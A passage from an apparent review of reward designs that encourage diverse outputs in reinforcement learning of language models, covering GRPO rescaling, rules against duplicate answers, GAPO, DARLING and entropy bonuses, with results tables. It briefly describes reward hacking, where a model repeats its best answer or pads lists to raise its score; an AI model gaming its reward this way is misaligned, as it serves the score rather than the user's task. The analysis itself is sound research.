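| GRPO | Yes | 21.1 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 97.9 | 71.2 |

The filter raised the average score in all 11 tested combinations of algorithm, model and input type, although some individual scores fell slightly. The gains were larger and more consistent than those from the diversity weights in *From the Inside Out*. Stronger filtering also made the reasoning depend more on the prompt, which supports the view that the two improvements are connected.

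The explanation is less certain than the benefit. When Wang and colleagues varied the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, the entropy changed much more than the dependence on the prompt did. If these two terms were the main cause of template collapse, reducing them to zero should largely cure it, so the noise in low-variance updates may matter more. In FrozenLake, they made the ground more slippery to add randomness to the rewards. The filter's advantage disappeared when 80% or more of the movement was random, because a large variance no longer meant that some attempts were better than others.

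With a majority-vote reward, the same filter could do harm. If a share s of the responses gives the most common answer, the variance of the rewards is s(1 − s), which is highest when half of the responses agree and zero when they all do. The filter would therefore discard the questions the model answers most consistently, but Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by keeping those questions.

Comparing answers across questions would expose a fixed ordering in jigsaw puzzles, and this check is easier to transfer to math problems. If the most common answer is "1" for 12 of 16 unrelated problems, the model has probably stopped using the questions, and the program can detect this without the correct answers.

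## Listing several candidate answers in one response: duplicates

Some tasks call for several answers, such as possible diagnoses for a patient, and developers can train a model to list them all in one response. If the reward counts correct entries, the model may get a higher reward by repeating its best guess in every slot than by listing alternatives. A rule against repeats, like the validity check for jigsaw puzzles, stops exact copies but not the same answer in different words.

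### Three slots and one correct answer

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to reason about a question once and then give K different answers. The main reward is the number of answers that appear in the answer key Y*:

R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

On its own, this formula rewards repetition. Suppose a question has one correct answer, the response has three slots, and the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each slot adds its answer's probability to the expected reward, so the model does best by putting A in every slot. The list A, A, A earns 1.5 on average, although it contains the correct answer only half the time. The list A, B, C always contains the correct answer but earns 1.0.

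| List | Every correct slot counts | Repeats count once | Zero if any answer repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, A, B | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If repeats count only once, A, B, C is the best list even without a penalty. Puri and colleagues chose the stricter rule in the last column. Their program converts the answers to a standard form and sets all the rewards to zero if any two match. They describe their reward as equivalent to pass@K when a question has one correct answer. This is true only because of the rule, since without it A, A, A could earn 3 points on one question.

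They also trained a version that states a confidence for each answer. Its reward subtracts the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). When a question has only one correct answer, the confidences must not add up to more than 1. These additions would not remove the incentive to repeat an answer. Listing A, A, A with a confidence of one third in each slot would earn about 1.22, while listing A, B, C with the true probabilities as confidences would earn about 0.79.

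### Results with the rule in place

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per problem on three tasks. In DDXPlus, a set of medical cases, several diagnoses can be correct. In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs, and any program that passes the tests is correct. The third task uses HotPotQA trivia questions, which each have one correct answer, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it.

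The table compares their method with a model trained to give one answer, which they either sampled three times or asked for three answers in one response. All figures except the token counts are percentages, and the MBPP counts are converted to shares of the three slots. "Single pick" is the accuracy of the first answer in a list, or of one sample chosen at random.

| Task | Method | Correct | Distinct | Single pick | Tokens |
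|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One-answer training, three samples | 62 | 62 | 50 | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | One-answer training, asked for three | 67 | 99 | 42 | 695 |
| DDXPlus | Three-answer training | 79 | 100 | 42 | 677 |
| MBPP | One-answer training, three samples | 33 | 70 | 29 | 512 |
| MBPP | One-answer training, asked for three | 32 | 64 | 35 | 695 |
| MBPP | Three-answer training | 45 | 99 | 49 | 235 |

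(On DDXPlus, the two accuracy columns evidently use different standards, because a random pick from answers that are right 62% of the time would also be right 62% of the time.)

Puri and colleagues do not report a run without the rule against repeats, but the baselines suggest its effect. On DDXPlus, the model trained to give one answer already produced 99% distinct answers when the prompt asked for three, so the rule could add little. On MBPP, the share of distinct answers rose from 64% to 99%. The rule is the most likely cause of that increase, because the basic reward gives the same score to a copy of a working program as to a new one.

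Results on the trivia questions were similar to those on DDXPlus. Both models gave distinct answers when asked for three, and three-answer training raised the average number of correct answers per list from 0.23 to 0.27.

Single-pick accuracy on DDXPlus fell from 50% to 42%, but it fell just as far when the researchers asked the one-answer model for a list. The loss therefore seems to come from listing several answers rather than from the new reward, which did not repair it. On MBPP, three-answer training improved even the first program in the list.

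### The same answer in different words

Whether a reworded answer earns any reward depends on how the program checks answers. On DDXPlus, an answer must match the key exactly. A model could list both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", two names for the same inflammation that appeared in Puri and colleagues' samples for one case. The pair would not break the rule against repeats, but the second name would earn nothing unless the key also contained it.

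On MBPP, the tests accept any program that works, so three rewordings of one correct program can earn 3 points. One task was to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The trained model's first and third programs both converted the numbers to text and compared the lengths, but the third stored the text in variables first. The second program counted digits by repeated division. Puri and colleagues count programs as distinct if their syntax trees (diagrams of the code's structure) differ, and storing a value in a variable is enough to change the tree. The 99% in the table therefore overstates how many different methods the model found.

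In *Vector Policy Optimization*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out that the rule deters only direct duplicates. Their reward compares answers by what they achieve instead of by their wording. In their maze task, a route gets separate scores for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. The program draws random sets of weights for these scores, finds the highest-scoring route in the list under each set, and averages those routes' weighted scores.

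If only gold and diamonds count, with weights w and 1 − w, a route that collects all the gold and no diamonds scores w, which averages 0.5 across the possible weights. Adding a copy of that route, or a different path with the same result, doesn't change the average. Adding a route that collects all the diamonds raises it to 0.75, because the program can use whichever route scores higher for the given weights.

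After training Qwen3-4B, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured the average distance between the score vectors of 30 routes per maze. It was 1.01 with this reward and 0.19 with a fixed reward for each answer in the list. The best of the 30 routes scored 0.59 with this reward and 0.44 with the fixed one, even though the researchers judged it by the fixed weights. Greater distance alone did not explain the gains. On MuSiQue, a reading task, the fixed reward produced more varied scores (0.81 against 0.59) but a worse best answer (0.63 against 0.83).

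This method needs a reward with several parts that favor different answers. On UltraFeedback, a set of chat prompts, the five parts mostly favored the same answers, and the method did no better than ordinary training. The method would also treat two programs as the same if they pass the same tests, even if they use different algorithms.

### Matching a list to reference perspectives

When answers are whole sentences, exact matching is useless. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to list the range of reasonable views on a situation, such as playing video games instead of working when there is no work to do. The reward has three parts:

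- up to 1.5 for coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the list matches;
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed;
- up to 0.2 for format, with a deduction of 0.2 if the list contains near-duplicate lines.

The format part can't fall below zero, so the deduction can cancel it but can't reduce the rest of the reward. The uniqueness part is 0.3 for a list with no duplicates and 0.2 if more than 80% of the perspectives are distinct. One near-duplicate in a well-formatted list of ten therefore lowers the reward by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the same amount the model gains by matching a second, third or fourth reference out of five.

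A small language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then measures how similar two sentences are by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A line can match a reference only if the cosine is at least 0.70. Sentences about one situation often share phrases from the question or common moral and legal terms, which makes different views look alike, so Fu and colleagues mask frequent words from the prompt. They also accept a match only if the line and the reference are each other's closest partner, and then remove both from the pool, so each reference can count only once even if the list contains several rewordings of it.

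In a test on reworded references, the matching was entirely correct in 99.0% of cases with one to five lines and at least five references, and in 86.7% of cases with three to five lines and three references. Extra lines can make matching less reliable, and an accidental match would still earn a reward.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with four different weights on uniqueness. In the table, agreement is another model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how well the response expresses the reference views. The first figure in each pair is for situations with five references, and the second is for situations with ten.

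| Coverage : uniqueness | Agreement with references | Distinct perspectives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 / 42.1 | 91.4 / 89.8 |
| 5 : 1 | 54.6 / 42.3 | 97.7 / 98.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 98.5 / 98.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 / 32.0 | 99.0 / 99.2 |

Even without the uniqueness reward, about 90% of the perspectives were distinct. This fits the three-slot example, where counting repeats once leaves little incentive to repeat. A small uniqueness reward removed most of the remaining duplicates without lowering agreement. Larger weights raised uniqueness by about one more point but lowered agreement by 5 to 11 points. One likely reason is that short lists are easier to keep free of duplicates, and a list with a single perspective gets the full uniqueness reward.

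Without the uniqueness reward, responses also kept growing after step 20, which Fu and colleagues call reward hacking. The coverage reward doesn't penalize extra lines, and each one might match another reference, so a model can gain by adding lines even if repeats count only once. The researchers do not report a run without the 0.2 deduction for near-duplicates, so the deduction's separate effect is unknown.

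The matching method mattered much more for agreement. When they replaced it with one that let several lines match the same reference, agreement fell from 54.6 to 39.4 with five references and from 42.3 to 29.8 with ten. The method they replaced also masks shared words, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting repeats once.

The measured uniqueness of 98% may overstate how many of the perspectives people would find different. In a sample response about stealing from a corrupt government to repay its victims, the trained model listed 13 perspectives. "Right to property" and "Duty not to steal" were both reasons not to take someone else's belongings without permission, and "Rule of law" overlapped with "Duty to uphold the law". The training data make such overlap more likely because they began as separate lists of values, rights and duties, which often express the same idea.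 The researchers removed many of these duplicates, but about 9% of the situations still had some.

### Rewarding dissimilar solution outlines

In *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a list as a step toward one final answer. The model writes one to five short outlines of ways to solve a math problem, selects one, and works it out. The prompt for creating the initial training examples asks for outlines that differ in method. During reinforcement learning, a diversity bonus encourages such differences:

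bonus = 0.5 × d × sin(π/2 × (t − 20)/180),

where t is the training step and d is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of outlines. The bonus is zero for the first 20 steps, reaches half of its full weight at step 80, and reaches full weight at step 200. The idea is to let the model learn to solve problems before it explores more widely. A correct final answer is worth 1 point throughout, so diversity gains weight relative to correctness without the reward for correctness shrinking. A response with a wrong final answer gets no bonus.

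Because the bonus depends on the average similarity across all pairs, a single duplicate lowers it only slightly. Suppose every pair among five outlines has a similarity of 0.5, which gives a final bonus of 0.25. If one outline becomes an exact copy of another and the other similarities stay the same, only one of the ten pairs changes to a similarity of 1. The bonus falls by just 0.025 points, to 0.225.

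Cao and colleagues show a response that still contained this kind of overlap. The task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval. The first and fifth outlines both proposed evaluating the quadratic at 0, ½ and 1 and then optimizing the coefficients. The duplicate did no harm, because the model chose the fourth outline, which used Chebyshev polynomials, and found the correct answer of 17.

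They tested the bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without it and compared ways of measuring similarity. The table gives the average pass@3 on AIME 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Version | Average pass@3 |
|---|---|
| No diversity bonus | 61.0 |
| Bonus at full weight from the start | 63.5 |
| Gradual bonus, similarity from shared words | 63.1 |
| Gradual bonus, similarity judged by a language model | 64.8 |
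| Gradual bonus, similarity from embeddings | 64.9 |

The bonus added 3.9 points when it increased gradually and 2.5 when it did not, so most of the benefit came from the bonus itself. Measuring shared words did worse than embeddings, as expected, because a model can satisfy that measure by rephrasing an outline, but it still did better than no bonus. A much larger embedding model raised the average only to 65.4, so finer measurement seems to matter little here.

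The schedule affects easy problems less than its formula implies. If all eight sampled responses to a problem are correct and properly formatted, their correctness and format rewards are equal and cancel. Their total rewards can then differ only through the diversity bonus and a reward for choosing an outline the model is confident in. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the diversity bonus can affect these updates even while its weight is small.

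### When only one answer is plausible

A rule that requires three distinct answers applies even when the model has only one good answer. Suppose the model assigns all its probability to A, and A is correct. If repeats count once, A, A, A earns 1 point, the same as A followed by two wrong answers, so the repeats act as blanks. Under Puri and colleagues' rule, A, A, A earns nothing, so the model has to add two answers to which it assigns no probability.

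The reward for correct answers deducts nothing for wrong ones, so the model isn't penalized for these invented answers, but the user has to sort through them. In Puri and colleagues' sample response to a case of coughing blood and fever, the model settled on pulmonary embolism and pneumonia, then went back and forth between tuberculosis and a fungal infection because the prompt required three diagnoses. It chose tuberculosis, which was in the answer key, although its first answer, pulmonary embolism, was not.

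Extra slots were still useful on DDXPlus, where the key for that case contained nine diagnoses. As Puri and colleagues raised K from 2 to 5, the share of correct entries fell from 78% to 62%, but the number of correct diagnoses per list rose from about 1.6 to 3.1. Each additional slot added about half a correct diagnosis on average. When a question has only one correct answer, by contrast, at least four of five distinct entries must be wrong.

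The model could warn the user about weak entries by giving invented answers a confidence near zero. This did not work well on the trivia questions. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the correct answer. The average gap between the confidence in the first answer and its accuracy was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence.

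Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the model choose how many outlines to write. A correct response with one outline has no pairs to compare, so it gets the average diversity score of the correct responses in its group that have several. The model therefore doesn't need to add a poor outline to a good one. But if every response has one outline, none gets a bonus, and the diversity term can't lead the model back to writing several. Initial training on examples with several outlines helps prevent this.

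They also varied the maximum number of outlines. The average pass@3 on the same four tests was 60.8 with a maximum of two, 64.9 with five, and 63.2 with seven. They attribute the drop at seven to redundant or weak outlines that make it harder to select a good one.

A designer could also let the list vary in length and deduct c points for each wrong entry. An answer with probability p then adds p − c(1 − p) to the expected reward, so it is worth including only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 0.25, the cutoff is 0.2. In the three-slot example, the model would gain by listing A and B, while C would make no difference. A model that is certain of A would list only A.

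## Rewarding different answers to the same question, and the effect on accuracy

Under GRPO, a program can compare the responses to a question and give a higher reward to those that differ from the rest. If every valid answer is equally good, rewarding variety doesn't reduce accuracy. On most tasks, however, some answers are wrong, so the diversity term conflicts with the reward for accuracy. The size of the term doesn't reliably indicate how strong this conflict is, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group.

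### Picking one item from a list

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked chatbots 100 times to pick one country from a list. ChatGPT-4o chose Japan 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose it 87% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 chose Germany 82% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the list before each request, ChatGPT-4o still chose Japan 73% of the time, so the bias was mostly toward the country rather than its position in the list.

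Their remedy, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), calculates each reward from the whole group of responses. For a list of L items, a response that names an item on the list earns

1 − (f − 1/L),

where f is the share of the group's valid responses that chose the same item. A response that names anything else earns −1.

If the list has four countries and the model gives ten responses, two of which are invalid, the program calculates f from the other eight.

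| Response | Number | f | Reward | Minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Spain | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Not on the list | 2 | – | −1.0 | −1.3 |

"Japan" still has a positive advantage because the invalid responses pull the average down. With only the eight valid responses, "Japan" would be 0.125 below the average and "Spain" 0.375 above it. The model therefore learns to stay on the list before its choices even out much. It also can't gain by choosing a different answer from outside the list, since even the most overused item on the list earns at least 1/L.

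The model learns nothing from a group in which every response is "Japan". If it gives that answer 87% of the time, this would happen in about a third of groups of eight, which still leaves plenty of groups to learn from.

Anschel and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on random lists of 4 to 12 items, then tested the models on ten new lists of eight items, with 100 requests per list. They measured how far the choices were from an even split, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even. The trained models scored below 0.1, while the untrained versions and the three commercial chatbots all scored above 0.3.

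The trained model also varied its answers more when the request didn't include a list. Across 500 requests per category, such as naming a city or a celebrity, training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average from 24 different answers to 147. In ten samples printed in the paper, the untrained model told the same joke about atoms every time, while the trained model told it five times.

They also tested the 32-billion-parameter model on about 200 questions from each of several standard benchmarks. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible matching. The model probably got no worse at arithmetic but wrote its answers in a less consistent format. Scores rose from 55.5% to 57.9% on a coding test and fell from 67.5% to 65.6% on a general knowledge test. With so few questions, changes of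 about two points could easily be due to chance.

These results compare the model before and after training on a task where any listed item was an acceptable choice. A perfect policy for this task picks from the list at random, which would be useless on the four-field form. Anschel and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is hard to extend to tasks where accuracy and diversity conflict.

### When every response is equally accurate

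Suppose four responses to a math problem are all correct and earn 1 point each, but the program deducts 0.01 from two of them for resembling each other. The average reward is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the two penalized responses have an advantage of −1 and the other two have +1.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
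|---|---|---|
| Two correct, two wrong, no deduction | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two correct, one of them with the deduction, two wrong | 1, 0.99, 0, 0 | +1.01, +0.99, −1.00, −1.00 |
| All correct, two with the deduction | 1, 1, 0.99, 0.99 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All wrong, two with the deduction | 0, 0, −0.01, −0.01 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The deduction hardly matters when the group contains both correct and wrong responses, but when accuracy is tied, training pushes down two correct responses as hard as if they were wrong. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, even a deduction of 0.001 would produce the same advantages. The upper limits on λ for the four-field form don't prevent this, because they compare average rewards before the rescaling.

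Ties in accuracy also become more common as a model improves. If a model is right half the time on a problem, all the responses in a group of eight are equally accurate less than 1% of the time. At 90% accuracy, this rises to 43%, so a diversity term that barely matters early in training can determine a large share of the updates later.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, present this effect as an advantage. They trained models to consider questions about opinions, ethics and social bias from the viewpoints of several people. Their reward is a weighted sum,

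R = δ × R_acc + (1 − δ) × R_div,

where R_acc measures accuracy and R_div averages eight measures of how varied the wording is. The variance of the total reward within a group is

Var(R) = δ² Var(R_acc) + (1 − δ)² Var(R_div) + 2δ(1 − δ) Cov(R_acc, R_div).

If all the responses are equally accurate, R_acc is constant, so Var(R_acc) and the covariance are both zero. Only the middle term remains, so the model can still learn from a group that would otherwise provide no training signal.

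Under the same formula, the weight has no effect in a tied group. The standard deviation of R is (1 − δ) times that of R_div, and dividing by it cancels the factor (1 − δ). Wang and colleagues tried four diversity weights between 0.05 and 0.3 and chose 0.1, but all four would have had the same effect in tied groups.

When every response in a group is wrong, the update makes the responses with the most varied wording more likely. This might help the model try new approaches to a hard question. It might also just teach the model to vary the wording of its wrong answers, since the reward doesn't measure which response came closest to being correct.

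Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that their diversity term leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof assumes that the term's contributions cancel over the course of a response, leaving only a constant that depends on the question. Every response to a question would then get the same diversity reward, so Var(R_div) would be zero. The actual score varies from response to response, so the proof doesn't cover it.

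There are several ways to keep a small reward term from having a large effect. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) apply their penalty only after discarding any group in which the responses all succeed or all fail. A designer can also leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that the advantages in the all-correct group above are only ±0.005.

GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO, instead normalizes each term separately before adding them up. In the all-correct group, the accuracy term is then zero and the diversity term is ±1, so a diversity weight of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.1. In a group with two correct and two wrong responses, the accuracy term is ±1 and the weighted diversity term is still about ±0.1, so diversity contributes about the same amount in both groups. This works only if the designer applies the weight after normalizing. Normalizing would cancel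 a weight applied earlier in every group, and diversity would count as much as accuracy. Dividing the sum by the group's standard deviation would also bring back the original problem.

### Adding or multiplying

A designer can also multiply the reward for accuracy or quality by a measure of diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DARLING. A trained classifier identifies which responses to a prompt mean the same thing, and a response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two are unique, the two similar jokes each have a diversity of 2/3 and the unique ones each have a diversity of 1.

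When the quality score is multiplied by the diversity score, a wrong answer gets no reward if its quality score is zero, however unusual it is, so a group of only wrong answers produces no update. Multiplying doesn't help when every answer is correct, because the rewards then differ only in diversity. If the program divides by the standard deviation, the common correct answers again get a clearly negative advantage.

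Multiplying quality by diversity has two other weaknesses. With graded quality scores, a worse but more unusual response can earn a higher reward. For example, a response with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 1/3 earns 0.3, while one with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 1 earns 0.5. If quality scores can be negative, a larger diversity factor makes a negative score more negative, so the reward penalizes diversity among bad responses instead of encouraging it.

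Li and colleagues compared the product of quality and diversity with their sum by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the sum, they normalized quality and diversity separately, much as in GDPO. GPT-4o judged the win rates in the table, which are percentages. The last column is the number of responses to the same prompt that differ in meaning.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, creative writing | ArenaHard, hard prompts | Distinct responses |
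|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |

Adding the quality and diversity scores gave similar results to multiplying them. Training on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct responses, and both methods brought them back. Li and colleagues prefer the product mainly because it doesn't require choosing a weight or matching the scales of the two scores.

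The "quality only" row overstates how much diversity improved quality, because that model used GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the DARLING model did not. Li and colleagues tested this difference separately:

| Reward | Division by standard deviation | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, creative writing | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
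| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Without the division, the diversity factor added 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on creative writing, which is within the margin of error. Much of the apparent gain in quality therefore came from dropping the division. The gain in distinct responses, from 2.28 to 5.49, came from the diversity factor. Li and colleagues explain that quality scores from a model are noisy, and that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise when the responses in a group have nearly equal scores, because the standard deviation is then small. On math problems, where rewards are exactly 0 or 1, they found that the division made little difference.

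Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, similarly scale each reward, dividing it by 1 plus the response's total similarity to the other responses in the group, as measured with embeddings. Suppose four solutions are correct, three are practically identical, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The three copies earn 1/3.5 = 0.29 each and the fourth earns 1/2.5 = 0.40.

Survey statistics provides the justification for dividing each response's reward by how common its solution method is. If the model uses one method in nine of ten responses and another in the tenth, the first contributes to the update nine times as often. The division makes the two methods count about equally. This correction is exact only if different methods have almost no similarity, but two solutions to the same problem share many words and numbers, so the adjustment is probably much weaker in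 practice.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that both sums and products can rank a worse policy above a better one. Its example has three possible answers, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. The table shows some cases for a large group, where a response's diversity is the share of the other responses that give a different answer.

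| Probability of A, B and C | Accuracy | Average accuracy × diversity | Average best of two, under changing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When the reward is correctness multiplied by diversity, a policy that is wrong a third of the time scores more than twice as high as one that is always right but usually answers A. Wrong answers earn nothing, but they make the correct ones rarer, which raises the diversity score of the correct ones. If A were the only correct answer, a policy would earn the highest average reward by being wrong half the time.

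The last column shows GX-Chen and colleagues' alternative. The program randomly chooses a reward function that accepts only A or one that accepts only B, samples two answers, and counts only the better one. The best policy still divides its answers evenly between A and B, but the always-correct 90/10 policy now ranks above the one that is wrong a third of the time. This method needs a set of plausible reward functions, which is natural when users have different tastes but less so for a math problem with an answer key.

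The objection is weaker for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards than it appears from the table. GRPO adjusts each response according to its own reward, without accounting for its effect on the rewards of the others. Under the product, a wrong response earns zero and a correct one earns at least zero, so the update never favors a wrong response over a correct one in the same group, although it can when quality scores are graded.

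### One attempt or many

The effect on accuracy depends on how many attempts the model gets. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose training raises p, the probability that a single sample is correct, by a fifth. On a problem with p = 1/2, pass@1 rises by 10 points, while pass@512 was already almost 100%. On a problem with p = 1/512, pass@1 rises by only 0.04 points, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@N at large N, training has to make rare correct solutions more likely.

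He and colleagues found that GRPO seldom makes improbable correct answers more likely. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GRPO raised the success rate for up to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the original. They also examined individual proofs from training and found that GRPO had usually made the most probable correct proofs more likely, but almost never the least probable ones.

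The remedy multiplies the reward for a correct proof by a factor that depends on its probability rank within the group. The factor is 0.75 for the most probable response and rises almost to 1 for the least probable. Failed proofs still earn zero. This substantially improved pass@N at large N but slightly reduced it at one and two attempts.

They also counted how many of the 9,600 training problems each version solved within 32 attempts during a single pass through the data. The original model solved 7,707, standard GRPO 7,860, and the best version with the rank factor 8,065. But that version also had a stronger KL penalty and made two updates per batch instead of one. A run with both changes but no rank factor solved 8,008, so the rank factor added only 57 problems, or 0.6% of the total.

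The table shows how diversity terms changed the results of GRPO in this and other comparisons, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Lean proofs | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Small loss | Substantial gain at large k |
| Li and colleagues, four math contests | Qwen3-4B-Base | +3.5 | +7.6 (k = 128) |
| Li and colleagues, four math contests | Qwen3-14B-Base | +1.9 | +10.2 (k = 128) |
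| Chen and colleagues, five math tests | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +1.9 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, five math tests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +0.9 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, six mixed tests | Four models | +1.0 | – |

Li and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a diversity term can improve both pass@1 and the success rate over many attempts. They sampled 256 responses to each problem, which reduces the noise in results from small contest sets. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised pass@1 from 14.3% to 23.4%, and DARLING raised it to 26.9%. At 128 attempts, GRPO raised the success rate from 50.2% to 53.4%, while DARLING raised it to 61.0%.

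The average gain of 1.9 points in Chen and colleagues' comparison comes mostly from three problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, or two more of its 30 problems, and accuracy on AMC rose by 2.5 points, or one problem. Of the three larger tests, one rose by 0.2 points and the other two did not change. When Chen and colleagues applied the same adjustment to a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, the gains were spread more widely, with 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 on OlympiadBench.

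In Wang and colleagues' comparison, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test. The exceptions were a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on ethical dilemmas and commonsense questions, which fell by 2.7 and 2.5 points. Both tests have one correct answer per question, but so does GSM8K, where the same model improved by 1.8 points. On a survey of opinions from different countries, pass@5 fell during training without the diversity term and rose with it.

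### How many correct solutions a problem has

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why some researchers improve accuracy by encouraging varied responses while others improve it by discouraging them. Researchers usually encourage variety with an entropy bonus, which raises the reward for responses that are improbable under the model. An entropy penalty lowers the reward for those responses.

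The analysis begins with a model that maximizes its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. All correct responses get the same factor, so if one correct solution starts out ten times as likely as another, it also gains ten times as much probability.

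Limited sampling makes this worse. Suppose a common correct solution has a probability of 30%, a rare one has 3%, and β is set so that training multiplies the probability of a rewarded solution by 5 before normalizing. If training finds both, their probabilities rise to 65% and 6%. But 16 samples will miss the rare solution 61% of the time, and then it earns no reward and its probability falls to 1.4%.

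With an entropy bonus of strength γ, the reward becomes

r − γ × log π₀,

where π₀ is the response's probability under the starting model. If γ is half of β, the best policy starts from the square root of each probability, which favors rare responses. The next table applies this to the same two solutions, assuming that training finds both and that the other 67% consists of 67 different wrong answers with a probability of 1% each.

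| Reward | Common solution (%) | Rare solution (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0 | 3.0 | 67.0 |
| Correctness only | 64.7 | 6.5 | 28.9 |
| Entropy bonus for all responses | 26.6 | 8.4 | 65.0 |
| Entropy penalty for all responses | 89.8 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Bonus for correct responses only | 64.1 | 20.3 | 15.7 |
| Bonus for correct, penalty for wrong responses | 74.6 | 23.6 | 1.8 |

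A bonus for all responses makes both the rare solution and 67 rare errors more likely, so accuracy is much lower than with no bonus. A penalty for all responses removes most of the errors but also halves the rare solution's share. Gai and colleagues avoid this conflict by treating correct and wrong responses differently, a method they call differential smoothing (last row).

The last two rows improve partly because a bonus for correct responses increases the reward for being correct. Gai and colleagues therefore compare policies that stay equally close to the starting model. They prove that a bonus for only correct responses can then match or exceed the accuracy of a bonus for all responses. The proof uses the same ratio of γ to β for both bonuses, so both divide the probability among the correct solutions in the same proportions. In the table, for example, the common solution is 3.2 times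 as likely as the rare one under both bonuses.

The general bonus lowers accuracy only when the errors are scattered. If the 67% were a single wrong answer, the bonus would raise accuracy from 71% to 81%, because it takes probability away from the model's most likely answer. The penalty would lower accuracy to 61%. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer therefore needs the opposite reward term from one that makes many unrelated mistakes.

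To test when a general entropy bonus helps, Gai and colleagues measured the average number of different correct solutions per problem in four tasks, using 200 problems from each. They then measured how adding the bonus to GRPO changed pass@8. The tasks included Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and Countdown, in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

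| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Math | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

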